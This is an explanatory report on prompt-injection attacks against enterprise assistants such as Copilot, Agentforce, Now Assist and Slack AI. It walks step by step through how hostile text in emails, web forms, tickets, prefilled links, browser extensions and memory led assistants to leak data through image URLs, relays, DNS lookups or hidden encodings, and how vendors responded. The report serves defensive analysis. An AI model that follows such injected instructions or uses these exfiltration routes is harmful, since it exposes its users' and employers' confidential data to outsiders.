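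Whether an attack needs a click also depends on how the data leaves. In EchoLeak's first version, the model followed instructions in the same kind of email, but the data left through a link that the victim had to click. Changing the link to an image removed the click. A flaw that a software maker has assessed as requiring the user's cooperation can therefore become more serious if someone finds a way to send the data out automatically, even if the injection stays the same. In a similar case, according to Antipov, SearchLeak had used a relay through Bing that needed at least one click by the victim, and ReLeak then used a similar relay without a click.

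Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could have used. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it and called it an extended variant of thefts already demonstrated against a dozen products. Both can be right, because stealing data through a web address was not new, and Ravia's claim is based on the limits of the earlier demonstrations, in which the user had to point the chatbot at the hostile text or the attacker could get only a narrow selection of data.

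### Closing exits one at a time

Much of the protection around Copilot's answers broke the lethal trifecta by blocking the ways data could leave. Copilot removed links, and the browser refused to load images from unknown servers. After EchoLeak, Microsoft closed the route that Aim had reported. A year later, the same team got data out by a very similar route that used Bing instead of Teams.

Bing's addresses were already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025, though it is unknown whether Bing could have relayed a request in the same way then. EchoLeak had shown that the safety of an allowlist entry depends on everything the service behind it can fetch, which gave Microsoft a reason to check the other 28 entries for the same problem. If Microsoft did, it either missed the problem with Bing or introduced it later.

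The other two exits used things that Copilot can produce besides an answer on the screen. Faisal argues more generally that each new ability, whether displaying images, writing files or running code, became another way for data to leave. Closing exits is therefore open-ended work. The people who add a feature for saving a report as a PDF are probably thinking about layout, and may not know that another department's software will later follow the links in the file.

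The piecemeal approach still has some merit. Each repair left the feature in place for honest users. The attacks became public only after the repairs, and nobody has reported a theft by any of these routes. After May 2025, an outsider had to find another relay before repeating EchoLeak.

However, AI agents are making it easier to find new ways to get data out. Antipov describes how Cato's staff directed agents that drafted test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way, which weakens any defence that depends on the next route being hard to find.

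The alternative is to block all outgoing traffic and then allow exceptions. Microsoft had tried this for code, and its documentation guaranteed that programs run by Copilot could not send or receive anything over the network. The rule was right for the purpose, but there was a flaw in how Microsoft enforced it. A general ban still seems easier to maintain than a growing list of blocked routes, because testers have only one rule to check, but it needs the same hostile testing as everything else.

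On the input side, Reddy and Gujral propose strictly separating outside text from internal text. One version puts labels around the supplier's mail and tells the model not to obey anything between them, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. A stronger version never places an outsider's mail next to internal documents at all. That would have stopped all four attacks before any data could be sent out, but Copilot could then no longer compare the supplier's mail with the contract.

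Faisal quotes Cato's judgement that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, though Cato sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in saying so. The evidence supports that judgement on the injection itself, because in both years an email that looked like a normal request got past the classifier and the model followed it. The record is more mixed on the routes by which data leaves, where one known route was closed and three others were found and then closed.

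According to Antipov, agents that customers build with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same facility for running code, but nobody has confirmed whether the code flaw affected them too.

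## How do web forms, tickets and customer records reach the assistant?

EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an email, which at least shows who sent it. Much of what outsiders write to a company ends up in places where its origin is harder to see. For example, when a website visitor fills in a contact form, the software saves the answers in the customer database, next to records typed by the company's salespeople. Salesforce calls its version of this Web-to-Lead, where a lead is a potential customer. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) lists website visitors and conference attendees as typical users of such forms.

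Weeks later, a salesperson asks the assistant about the new leads. The assistant looks up the records with the salesperson's access rights and passes the visitor's text to the model along with everything else. The form field is therefore an input channel to the model, although its designer probably expected only people to read it.

An attacker can more easily predict that an employee will ask the assistant about a record than about an email. Aim had to write a long email on many subjects because it could not know what the employee would ask Copilot. But someone who fills in a sales form can be fairly sure that a salesperson will look up that lead, since following up leads is the salesperson's job.

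Andy Bennett, security chief of Apollo Information Systems, compares the method to cross-site scripting in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. In stored cross-site scripting, someone saves program code in a text field, such as a website's comment box, and the browsers of later visitors run it. Web developers can prevent this by converting the special characters in the comment so that browsers display the code as text. Language models have no equivalent of this conversion, or of the defenses against SQL injection.

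### ForcedLeak: a question from a possible customer

On 28 July 2025, Noma Labs, the research team of the security firm Noma Security, told Salesforce about an attack of this kind on Agentforce. Noma published the attack on 25 September, named it ForcedLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.4 (critical). It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

The researchers first looked for a field with enough room. They ruled out the name, company and email fields, which hold only 40 or 80 characters each, according to Noma's article, which Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*. The description field holds 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, far more than a product inquiry needs.

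They also asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered correctly, which they took as a sign that Salesforce had not restricted the model to sales topics. The harmful part of the attack was a question about leads, so such a restriction would probably not have stopped it.

In the test, the employee then told Agentforce to check a particular lead, answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results. The text in the lead's description field was written as a list of questions. One asked for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last asked for an image whose web address contained the answer.

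The employee's request told the assistant to do what the lead's text asked, which a request for a summary would not have done. Noma calls the request standard, and a busy salesperson might well make it, but Noma also describes its wording as the "final optimized prompt". The test therefore shows that the attack could work, but not how often it would work with other requests.

The page's content security policy allowed images only from servers on Salesforce's list. One domain on that list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. When the browser requested the image, it sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled. EchoLeak had needed a Teams server to pass the data on, which was unnecessary here because the researchers owned an approved domain.

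Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Willison (2025, *ForcedLeak*) called ForcedLeak a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug".

Salesforce took back control of the expired domain. On 8 September 2025, six weeks after the report, it also began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for the output of Agentforce and its other AI product, Einstein. In the Agentforce chat, according to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the software replaces every address that is not on the list with a placeholder before the answer appears, so the browser cannot request the address and the employee cannot click it. Administrators can add their own addresses, but PromptArmor, which sells security services, warns them against broad entries that cover sites where strangers can post content.

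In its alert to customers, Salesforce described the measure as protection "after a successful prompt injection". The model could still follow a stranger's instructions, and any hostile text already in a customer's database stayed there. Noma therefore advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

### Two more forms

In April 2026, Capsule Security, another security firm, published two attacks that also began with public forms. In the first, which it called ShareLeak, an agent that a customer had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio read submissions to a SharePoint form. Capsule filled a comment field with text that imitated a system message. This fits Ye and colleagues' measurements of other models, in which a text's style mattered more than the label around it. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026),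 such text could override the agent's intended task and make it send data to an attacker-controlled server.

Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 without customers having to do anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5, but the public record contains little about what Microsoft changed. The entry reproduced in stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as command injection, the same classification EchoLeak received, and its one-sentence description does not mention a form.

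Claw Times reports that data could still leak after the patch. The claim needs better evidence, because Claw Times was summarising another outlet's article and called a three-month-old patch four months old.

The second attack, PipeLeak, used a public lead form to reach Agentforce, seven months after Salesforce had begun removing untrusted addresses. According to Claw Times, Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that Agentforce now asks a person to confirm email actions by default. This fix suggests that the data left by email. Removing addresses from on-screen answers does not stop an agent from sending data in messages, and PromptArmor names human approval as one defence for agents that can send them. Its effectiveness depends on how carefully the employee reads each draft, a weakness Meta pointed out in its own rule. According to Capsule, Salesforce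 had not requested a CVE number for PipeLeak or issued a public advisory when the findings appeared.

In 2026, Salesforce had to fix the address removal itself. Zenity Labs, the research team of another security firm, reported an attack called SalesBleed in June and published it on 24 September. According to Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack started from the same Web-to-Lead form as ForcedLeak but got the data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Before a computer contacts a web address, it has to look up the name, and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner chose. Data placed in the name can therefore reach that server even if no page or image loads.

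Zenity used its text to request company names and deal sizes. The researchers wrote that they could have requested anything the agent's lookup tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that Zenity could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, so a stranger could use a web form to put a message in the company's own chat. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

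Salesforce's repairs after ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all addressed how data left the system or what the agent could do unsupervised. The web form still accepts text from anyone, as intended, and the sales team still wants the assistant to read it.

### When no employee asks anything

In these attacks on Agentforce, an employee or an ordinary business process had to bring up the record. Some companies let an agent answer incoming messages automatically, so an attacker can trigger it at any time by sending one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test in which Zenity copied the design of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. When the researchers emailed their copy, it replied with customer data from Salesforce. The attack needed neither an image nor an expired domain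 because the agent sent the data in its email reply.

The article expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports and describes many as overhyped, but it calls this one "sobering". Zenity attacked its own replica of McKinsey's agent, so the test does not show that the original would have failed in the same way. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

### Support tickets

Support tickets can also carry outside text to the assistant. Salesforce can create them from a web form (Web-to-Case) or an incoming email (Email-to-Case). At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity showed that instructions planted through these routes could stay in the records until a user's question led Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, to read them. Einstein could then corrupt or change other records. One of the researchers wrote on social media that they had rerouted all of a company's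 customer interactions through their own systems. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce told SecurityWeek it had fixed the flaw on 11 July.

The Decoder also describes Zenity's attack on software developers who connect Cursor, an AI coding tool, to Jira, a program for tracking bugs and tasks. A harmless-looking Jira ticket could make Cursor run code and leak passwords or access keys from the developer's computer. Someone who is only allowed to report bugs could therefore obtain credentials that the company never stored in Jira.

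### One agent enlists another in ServiceNow

In November 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a cloud software security firm, published an attack on Now Assist that he calls second-order prompt injection. The agent that read the hostile ticket had to find a second agent to do the damage because it could not do it by itself.

ServiceNow customers can run several agents with different tools. If one agent cannot finish a task, a program called the orchestrator looks for another that can. This feature, called agent discovery, works only if the agents belong to the same team, are marked as discoverable and use a language model that supports it. All three conditions hold by default. According to AppOmni, administrators who publish two agents to the same chat channel often don't realise that this also puts the agents in the same team.

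Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent sorted and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to open a ticket with instructions in its description.

When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the agent read the instructions. They told it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not. The first agent asked the second, which made the copy. The ordinary user could then open their own ticket and read the confidential text.

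By default, Now Assist agents act with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Both agents therefore had the administrator's rights from the beginning, and the second was more powerful only because it had a tool for changing records. ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket directly, but they did not stop the copying, because the request now came from an administrator. Nor did ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection, which was on throughout the tests.

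A list of trusted web addresses, like the one Salesforce introduced, would not have stopped this attack because the data never left ServiceNow. The attacker needed only a record that the agent could write to and the attacker could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

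TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* puts the blame on the AI, but in this test the attacker was an insider too, with an account that could open tickets. That makes the attack harder to start than ForcedLeak, which was open to anyone who could find the form. (BodySnatcher, a separate ServiceNow flaw, concerned how the platform established who a user was.)

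ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company clarified its documentation. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Costello said this was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

ServiceNow's reply is reasonable about agent discovery itself, since the feature exists so that agents can pass tasks to each other. It is less convincing about the defaults, because a customer who never chose to let a ticket-sorting agent call an agent that edits records is unlikely to have weighed the risk. Microsoft and Salesforce fixed their flaws on their own servers, but ServiceNow left each customer to check its own settings.

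AppOmni recommends two main changes. The first is to put tools that change records or send email into supervised mode, in which a person confirms each action. Costello found that the attacks succeeded only where tools ran without this confirmation. The second is to divide agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call one that edits records. This limits the damage from an injection to what that team can do, but does not stop the injection itself. AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for unexpected actions, and sells a product for this.

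### Who can write to which record

The same questions apply to any record an assistant can look up. Researchers have tested the routes through leads and support tickets, and Microsoft cites a case involving a calendar invitation. The CV is David C's hypothetical example, and the invoice note is an inference from how assistants retrieve business records. In each case, the actions an assistant could take depend on its tools and on the rights of the person asking.

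| Record | Who can write to it | Who later asks about it | What the assistant could do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anyone who finds the public form | A salesperson following up enquiries | Send out other customers' contact details or the sizes of deals; post phishing messages in Slack |
| Support ticket | A customer, by form or email; an employee with a basic account | A support worker or administrator sorting tickets | Copy a confidential ticket to where the attacker can read it; change records; give the attacker more rights |
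| Invoice note | A supplier, or someone posing as one | An accounts clerk deciding whether to pay | Misstate the agreed price; change the supplier's bank details, if it may edit them |
| CV | Any job applicant | A recruiter comparing candidates | Recommend the applicant; reveal details of the other candidates |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send the employee an invitation | The employee, asking about the day's meetings | Give false information about a meeting; reveal emails or other appointments |

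## What do side panels, overlays and prefilled links add to the risk?

The system looks up emails, leads and tickets and passes them to the model. Text can also reach the model from the link that opened the assistant. If the assistant sits in a panel that reads the page on the employee's screen, text from that page can reach the model too.

Panels that look alike can work quite differently. A buyer who opens a purchase order might see SAP's own panel, a bar that another software company has placed over SAP's page, and an assistant built into the browser, each with an option to summarise the order.

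### The application's own panel

A built-in panel gets most of its information from the application's servers, as Joule does with the buyer's token. The assistant in Adobe Experience Platform, Adobe's software for managing customer data, works similarly. When someone opens the panel, Adobe's system checks who they are and whether they may use the assistant. If they ask about the product, the system then applies content filters, finds relevant passages in Adobe's documentation and sends them to the language model with the question, according to Adobe's *Security overview of AI Assistant*.

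Such a panel rarely needs to click or type. To change an order, it sends the application a request, which the application can reject. The panel therefore bypasses few of the application's checks.

The panel is vulnerable mainly through the page around it. Browsers keep a live model of everything on a page, called the Document Object Model (DOM), which usually includes the box where the employee types a question. Other code with access to the page can read that box or write in it.

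### A panel from another supplier

WalkMe's Action Bar is an overlay that a company can show on top of any web application. SAP offers it with its own assistant as the Joule action bar. According to WalkMe's *How to Use the AI-Enabled Action Bar* (2026), the user chooses whether the model reads all visible content on the page, highlighted text, or the contents of a text field. The user can then click a button to insert the model's answer into a field.

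WalkMe can also operate the page for the user, with automated steps that click buttons, select from lists and fill in fields. The customer's staff record these steps in advance, and a conversation with WalkMe's chatbot can start them (WalkMe, 2026).

WalkMe (2026) advertises that this requires "no API dependencies, no code changes, and no integrations to build". An API is the interface one program uses to request data or actions from another. Bypassing the API saves customers work, but also removes the place where the application could apply separate rules to an assistant. The overlay works on a page that the buyer has already opened, so it doesn't have to pass either of the two checks that apply to Joule's request.

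An application maker's protections for its own assistant also do not cover another supplier's side panel. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce began removing untrusted web addresses from Agentforce's answers. If another supplier's panel answers a question about a Salesforce lead, that supplier has to remove such addresses itself.

Automatic filling may also bypass some of the page's own checks. WalkMe's *Auto-Steps* (2026) warns that filling a field automatically "does not trigger any site functionality" that typing would normally set off. For example, if a page checks the format of a bank account number as someone types it, that check might not run when an automated step fills the field. A well-designed application repeats the check on the server when the buyer saves, but not every application does.

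Overlays also let more outsiders put text in front of the model. WalkMe's *Action Bar* (2026) suggests that a salesperson open a potential customer's LinkedIn profile and have the bar draft a message. The potential customer wrote that profile, and because it never entered the company's systems, no filter on incoming mail or web forms has checked it. With WalkMe's help, Joule can follow employees to any web page, including a news article, according to the trade publication Techzine.

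The bar can also combine information from different applications. WalkMe's *Introduction to AI-Enabled Action Bar* (2026) describes an HR manager writing a performance review while the bar fetches colleagues' praise from a separate program and summarises it. Bringing the two together is useful but also risky, because it places text from a program where many people can write next to a confidential document.

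There is no known case of prompt injection against WalkMe or any similar overlay product. However, a supplier's comment on the order could make the model report a false delivery date, which the buyer then inserts into a field. WalkMe's design would make a more ambitious attack harder, because staff record the automated steps beforehand and a person clicks before generated text enters the page. WalkMe also advertises built-in "prompt safeguards" but doesn't explain in its brochure what they do. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because the published attacks on business assistants have concentrated on products such as Copilot and Agentforce, and nobody seems to have published a serious test of an overlay.

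The Chrome Web Store's *WalkMe Extension* (2026) page lists 2 million users for the Chrome extension alone. Administrators can install the extension so that employees cannot remove it, according to WalkMe's *User Extension Overview* (2026). The employer therefore largely decides where the overlay runs and what it reads. A competitor, Pendo, limits its extension to pages the customer has configured, and WalkMe lets customers restrict its AI features to particular pages, fields or groups of users. Such limits make sense because a bar for approving purchase orders, for example, has no obvious need to read LinkedIn.

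### Extensions that use someone else's assistant

Browsers now have their own assistants. SecurityWeek lists Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, as well as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, two browsers built around an assistant. Their side panels can process the current page or perform actions at the user's request. Much as with an overlay, the business application has already delivered the page and can detect only the employee's session. But the employer chose the overlay, while an employee may have chosen the browser without consulting the employer.

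An ordinary browser extension without AI can have similar access, and it can also click and type. According to StepSecurity's *Browser Extensions*, an extension with access to every site can read each page's content, but it needs further permissions to read login cookies or observe the browser's requests. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes extensions that replace the browser's own functions for sending data so they can intercept the data before it is encrypted.

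In July 2025 LayerX, a browser security firm, showed what this access allows when the page contains an assistant. It called the method "Man in the Prompt". LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes two demonstrations, both with an extension that had asked for no special permissions:

- On ChatGPT, the extension received a question from the researchers' server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab and asked it. It then sent the answer out and deleted the conversation, so the user's history showed nothing.
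- In Google Workspace, the extension typed into the Gemini side panel. Gemini can draw on the user's emails, contacts and documents, including files that colleagues have shared. The extension could use the panel even when the user had closed it.

LayerX reported the Gemini finding to Google but published no reply from the company. SecurityWeek reports that LayerX also tested the method on Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek.

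The model receives the extension's question as if the user had typed it, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions in documents will not catch it. Permission checks do not stop it either, because the session belongs to the user.

However, the attacker needs a hostile extension on the victim's computer, which is much harder to arrange than getting the victim's email address. Such an extension could already read any mail the victim had open. The assistant also gives it access to mail and files that are not on the screen, and can sort through them in one request, such as LayerX's example of listing all customers.

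According to LayerX, the attack requires a browser extension with "scripting access" to the assistant's page, which an extension that runs only on a shopping site does not have. LayerX therefore goes too far when it concludes that practically any user is vulnerable, based on its finding that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. LayerX also sells protection against risky extensions. StepSecurity gives a better reason for concern. It points out that extensions update themselves silently and change owners, so a new owner may make an extension hostile after an administrator has approved it as harmless.

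### An imitation of the panel

An extension can also display a fake copy of the assistant's panel without using the real assistant. SquareX, another browser security firm, published this attack in October 2025 in *AI Sidebar Spoofing*, which describes three demonstrations on Comet. In the first, a user asked how to sell cryptocurrency, and the fake panel gave plausible instructions with a link to a fake login page. In the second, a user asked for file-sharing sites, and the panel recommended one that obtained access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. In the third, a user asked how to install a common Mac program, and the panel's instructions were correct except for one command that gave the attacker control of the computer.

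SquareX also found that the attack could work on Brave, Edge and Firefox, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it worked on Atlas in early tests. The victim must first install a malicious extension, though TechRadar notes that the extension needs only minimal permissions.

This is closer to phishing than to prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to trick the real assistant. Better models and stricter filters in Comet would make no difference. None of the three demonstrations involved Joule, Agentforce or another business assistant, but a copy of an SAP panel could presumably misstate an order just as convincingly, and SAP's servers would have no record of the conversation.

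### SearchLeak: a link that asks the question

Many assistants accept a web address that contains a question. Someone can put such a link on an intranet page, and a colleague who clicks it finds the question already typed. If the assistant also runs the question immediately, whoever wrote the link has submitted a question as the colleague.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search did this until Microsoft fixed it in 2026. Dolev Taler of Varonis disclosed the flaw, called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), on 15 June. An attacker had to combine three weaknesses to steal data through a search link.

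The first was that Copilot treated the text in the link as an instruction from the signed-in user. The victim clicked once on a link to a Microsoft address, and Copilot began searching their mailbox. In Taler's demonstration, the instruction was to put an email's title into the address of an image.

The second was a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft had a safeguard that wrapped Copilot's answer in a format browsers display as plain text, so that an image instruction would appear as characters and load nothing. But the answer appeared on screen piece by piece as the model wrote it, and the safeguard wrapped it only at the end. By then, the browser had already processed the image instruction and requested the image.

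The third weakness was a relay like the one through Teams in EchoLeak. The page could load images from Bing, whose search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture and has Bing's servers fetch it for analysis. Bing therefore contacted the attacker's server, using an address that contained the email's title.

Companies often put one-time login codes in email subject lines, and an attacker who reads one within a few minutes may be able to use it. Copilot could also reach the victim's calendar, the text of their emails, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

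The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, while the CVSS score was 6.5, or medium. The score was lower because the attack required a click, but that is a small obstacle when the link leads to a genuine Microsoft page and the victim doesn't have to type a password or open an attachment. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and had no evidence of malicious use.

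Taler advises software makers to clean the model's output when displaying it and to review every permitted domain that fetches URLs on request. ReLeak showed that Bing still needed that review.

SearchLeak differs from EchoLeak at the first step. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email was among the retrieved documents, and the model wrongly followed it as an instruction. In SearchLeak, ordinary program code put the attacker's text in the place reserved for the user's question. The error was in that code, because it was reasonable for the model to follow text it received there.

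Links that submit a prefilled prompt automatically are easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document, which nobody knows how to prevent reliably. Any web developer can make a page show the prefilled text and wait for the user to press Enter, although some users will press it without reading.

### The same opening in other assistants

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot that also began with one click on a prefilled link. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive information from web addresses before fetching them, but only for the first request. After that, the attacker's server could answer each request with a new instruction, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what information Copilot would send. The theft continued even if the victim closed the tab.

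Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in January 2026. At the time, Varonis wrote that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. Five months later, it published SearchLeak, which started the same way in the enterprise product. Taler was surprised that the technique worked there, because business customers supposedly get extra protections.

A third attack, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), shows that a confirmation step helps only if it can't be switched off. An ordinary link only filled in the question box of consumer Copilot, and the user still had to press Enter. Adding an undocumented setting to the link removed that step. The researchers found the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. One answer included the setting's name and a claim that it was disabled, but it still worked.

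Once the prompt was running, Copilot could search services the user had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. It could also fetch web pages, so the prompt sent out stolen data by telling Copilot to summarise a page whose address contained that data. In one test, the stolen data included a password that someone had sent by email. Employers have some reason to care about this flaw in a consumer product, because employees may connect a work account to a personal assistant.

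Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-24301, has a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The weakness also affected Rovo, the business assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira. Rovo can draw on Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack as well as Atlassian's products. In August 2026, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described a one-click attack on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo showed no warning and asked for no confirmation. The attacker did not need to know which organisation the victim belonged to, because Atlassian directed the link to the victim's default organisation.

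### Preferences that outlast the click

A prefilled link can also affect later conversations. Many assistants now have a memory, where they store facts and preferences for future use, such as a buyer's preference for short answers. If a link adds an instruction to this memory, that instruction can influence answers weeks after the buyer has forgotten the link.

Microsoft's security researchers found companies using prefilled links for advertising. Their websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. The researchers call this practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. They examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

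All the senders were real businesses. One was a security vendor, and several prompts promoted health or financial sites. The companies needed little technical skill because free tools generate the links. The tools' makers market them as a way to raise a site's visibility in AI answers.

The figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract on an assistant's advice is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The study is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants in this way, but it shows little about how often they succeed.

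If the attack does succeed, the buyer who asks for a comparison of suppliers gets a slightly slanted one. As with the false price increase, blocking the routes by which data could leave does not help. Microsoft also points out that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may give more weight to what strangers write in its comment section.

CoSnitch included a way to plant a memory without a prefilled link. A user asked consumer Copilot to summarise a web page, and hidden text in the page made Copilot save an instruction. The summary looked normal. Changing the password or setting up the computer again would not have removed the instruction, because it was stored with the user's Copilot account. In one example, the researchers planted a statement that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, which could mislead a security team using the assistant.

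Overlays also have memory, and WalkMe's can carry information from one application to another. When an employee asks the Action Bar to scan a page for items to remember, it proposes five, which the employee can edit or delete before saving, so they have a chance to notice a strange entry. But the employee can save the result of an AI action to memory with a single click.

Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view and delete its saved memories in the settings, or turn memory off. Microsoft has also published searches that administrators can run to find suspicious AI links in their company's email and Teams messages and see who clicked them.

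## What changes when the assistant answers in a shared channel?

Most of the assistants described so far answer one employee in private. Software makers now also add assistants to group chats and channels, where several people can question the same assistant and read its answers. *'Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a shared version of Anthropic's Claude that appeared in Slack in June 2026.

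Delegated permissions suit a private chat, because the person whose rights the assistant uses is also the only person who reads the answer. In a group chat, everyone can read an answer that the assistant looked up with one person's rights, which can disclose a confidential file even if nobody intends harm. Anyone in the chat can also write text that the assistant reads, so an attacker there does not need an email or a web form to reach it.

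### An example with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a channel about a new warehouse. Ana manages the project and can read 1,200 of the company's files. Ben can read 900. Carla, a consultant from another firm, has a guest account and can read 40. Only 25 files are open to all three.

Ana asks the assistant in the channel why the opening date has moved. If the assistant works with Ana's permissions, it can search all 1,200 files Ana can open. But Ben, Carla or both lack access to 1,175 of them, so only 25 are safe to use in an answer that everyone in the channel will see. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when Carla asks a question, because 15 of the 40 files Carla can open are closed to Ana, Ben or both.

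A single answer uses only a few files, and those may all be among the 25. However, people tend to ask an assistant for things that are hard to find, and in a channel these are often things that other members cannot open.

The set of files the assistant can safely use can also shrink when someone joins the channel, even if no file's permissions change. If Ana and Ben can both open 700 files and Carla can open only 25 of those, the assistant could safely use all 700 before Carla joined but only 25 afterwards. If the channel shows its history to new members, Carla can also read every answer the assistant gave there before she joined.

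Suppose Carla is hostile and posts a long project update containing instructions for the assistant. A week later, Ana asks for a summary of the channel. The assistant reads Carla's post with Ana's rights, follows the instructions, and posts a figure from the budget in the channel, where Carla reads it. As in Costello's test on ServiceNow, the attacker only needs the data to reach a place they can already read.

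### Slack AI in 2024: a public channel with one member

In an early demonstration of how attackers can use chat messages against an assistant, the assistant answered privately. In August 2024, Slack AI could answer a member's questions using messages from across the workspace, the company's area in Slack. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test in which a developer had saved an API key, a password for programs, in a private channel. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel.

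The attacker created a public channel, stayed its only member, and posted instructions there. Slack AI searched public channels even for people who had not joined them. When the developer asked for the key, it retrieved the developer's message and the attacker's together. Its answer looked like an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. (Link previews, which a chat platform fetches automatically, can make such a click unnecessary.)

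The developer was unlikely to trace the answer to the attacker, because Slack AI cited only the private channel and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a second test, a user asked about messages from a colleague and received a phishing link. Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel that time, so its citations were unreliable but not always wrong.

PromptArmor reported its findings to Slack on 14 August, the day Slack AI began to include files in its answers. The firm had finished testing by then, but it warned that an attacker might no longer need an account, since an employee could download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search public channels, including those they had not joined, was "intended behavior."

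Slack's reply was accurate about public channels but did not address the private key. After PromptArmor published, Slack said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack's assistant is now called Slackbot, and administrators have more control over it. According to Slack, they can keep files out of its search results or allow only uploaded files. Web search is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can have Slack warn users before they open a web result. Slack also mentions a built-in security framework called "Slack AI Guardrails" but doesn't explain how it works in the same help text. Slackbot can still read all the public information in the workspace, so text posted in a public channel with a single member can still reach everyone else's assistant.

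### Using only what everyone may read

In *Position* (September 2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft propose a strict solution to the second problem. They argue that an assistant should use content only if every participant has permission to see it. Ordinary program code would check this before the model received anything, so the result would not depend on the model's judgment.

Under the rule, a retrieval system finds the documents that fit the question, then checks each one against the permissions of everyone involved, including anyone who will receive the answer. If one of them lacks access and the assistant acts alone, Bhatt and colleagues require the system to leave the document out. If a person reviews the assistant's work, the system may instead ask the person whose data it is for explicit consent. Ordinary retrieval for Ana searches all of Ana's files, while the rule permits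 only the 25 files that Ana, Ben and Carla have in common.

Bhatt and colleagues explain the need for this rule with an attack by email:

1. Bob, an outsider, sends Alice a friendly mail proposing a meeting. Hidden text in the mail tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that day of the month.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
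4. The draft suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob learns the figure.

Hiding information in an innocent-looking text like this is called steganography. A day of the month can encode only a number from 1 to 31, so Bob could not copy a whole contract this way, but a single revenue figure or price may be valuable enough to steal. Bhatt and colleagues give only this one example and do not measure how often the attack would succeed.

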